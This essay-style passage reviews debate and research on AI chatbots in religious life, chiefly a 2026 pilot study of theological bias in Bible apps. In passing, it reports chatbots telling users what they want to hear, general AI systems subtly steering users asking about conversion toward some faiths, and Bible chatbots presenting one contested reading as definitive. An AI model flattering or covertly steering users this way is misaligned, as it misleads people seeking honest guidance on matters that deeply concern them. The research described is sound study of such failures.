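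Phillips also chaired a panel on what AI is good for at the 2026 Religion Media Centre Festival. Pepinster reports in *AI can do so much for us* that most panellists saw AI as "conditionally good". Samuel Tranter, who researches Christian ethics at Oxford, was among the more cautious. He contrasted getting instant moral or spiritual advice with talking to someone who has a different history, worldview and spirituality. Like Snow, he values the friction between people, which he thinks helps sustain a good life. He also warned that people credit AI with empathy and consciousness it may not have.

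Kathryn Pritchard, who advises the Church of England's faith and public life team, praised AI as a research aid but warned that chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear and to smooth out nuances. She recommends writing sharper prompts and making it clear to the chatbot that the user is the creator. This is sensible advice for a researcher, but it is less useful to someone who asks a chatbot "Is God punishing me?" and badly wants a particular answer.

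In the same Lords debate as Snow, however, Lord Markham said that AI companions might be "genuinely transformational" for people who are isolated, vulnerable or neurodivergent. Some of these people have already had too much friction. A chatbot can also lead people to a church. Goswami told Wyatt about one called "Who Is Jesus?", through which about 150 people had reportedly come to faith and been put in touch with a local congregation. What happens to people after they talk to a chatbot may matter more than the fact that they used one.

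Another weakness of general chatbots is that they often leave religion out. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes three studies in which researchers from a group of universities found that AI systems sideline religious perspectives on matters such as grief, guilt and forgiveness. When users asked about converting, the systems subtly steered them towards some faiths and away from others.

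Pepinster quotes Phillips's panellists but reports only that he asked them questions, so their opinions shouldn't be taken as his. There is no known statement by Phillips about pastoral chatbots or studying the Bible with AI.

### Bible chatbots

Jonas Kurlberg, Phillips's co-author and co-editor, has studied Bible chatbots without him. In January 2026, Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues (2026) published *AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias*, a pilot study of how Bible apps answer questions on which Christians disagree. The study was the basis for that month's Cambridge workshop. The Bible Society, a charity that promotes the Bible, worked with them.

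Three of the six questions put to the chatbots were about theology and the other three asked for explanations of particular verses, according to the Church Times' *Bible Society backs testing of chatbots on scripture* (2026). Rees Green, in *Chatbots have 'evangelical' bias, says Bible Society*, quotes some of them, including "What does the Bible say about equality between men and women?" The researchers disguised their location so that the questions appeared to come from different countries. They then graded the answers partly on whether they took the author's intention into account, used one part of scripture to interpret another, and applied the passage to life.

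Most accounts mention four apps, but Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* names five chatbots: Bible GPT, Cross Talk, Biblia Chat, Bible Chat and ChatGPT. The most likely explanation is that the researchers compared four Bible apps with ChatGPT.

The researchers found "a clear leaning towards evangelical theologies", and the chatbots tended to be conservative about sexuality. Bible GPT leans this way because its developers trained it on evangelical Bible studies. None of the published accounts gives a percentage. If the researchers asked each of five chatbots each question once, they had only 30 answers per location, which is enough to notice a tendency but too few to measure it well.

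The word "bias" should be used carefully here, because the researchers say that no interpretation of the Bible is neutral, and many users of an evangelical app want evangelical answers. More seriously, the researchers found that the chatbots often presented one approach as definitive and left out the others. For example, a Catholic who asks what Jesus meant by "This is my body" might get a purely symbolic reading, with no mention that her own church teaches something else. Kurlberg worries that people take such answers for neutral fact, and Toby Beresford of the Bible Society says that 25 million people already use Bible Chat.

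American evangelicals have made nearly the opposite complaint. Religion Unplugged's *Human Influence Can Shape AI Responses to Theological Questions* describes a test of seven AI platforms by The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network. Some platforms gave "all sides" answers that included other religions. The Chinese model DeepSeek ranked first for theological accuracy, presumably as evangelicals judge it. The two results are compatible because developers of Bible apps can build in a tradition, while developers of general chatbots have reasons to avoid choosing one.

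The answers also had a pastoral tone, which surprised Kurlberg and his colleagues. ChatGPT began some with "Ah, the Bible!" and ended others with an offer "to walk with you through that conversation". A minister might make that offer to mourners, but ChatGPT can't accompany anyone as a minister can. Many readers will still find the tone kind, and some will have nobody else to ask.

Premier Christian News reported that Bobby Gruenewald, who runs the Bible app YouVersion, has said that even the best AI model misquotes scripture at least 15% of the time, and some as much as 60%. At a 15% error rate, a study sheet with ten quotations has about an 80% chance of containing at least one mistake, assuming that the errors are independent. YouVersion has so far avoided tools that answer theological questions, but the Bible Society is building one, with a pilot for Chinese speakers. It hopes the tool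 will draw people further into the text instead of giving them quick answers.

Zoltán Schwáb, one of Kurlberg's co-authors, doubts that Bible readers need quick answers, even correct ones. He wonders whether "wrestling with the biblical text is often more important than receiving the answer". If the purpose of reading is to change the reader, as he suspects, a perfectly accurate and even-handed chatbot could still hinder that change, though someone with an hour to prepare for a house group may reasonably want the answer.
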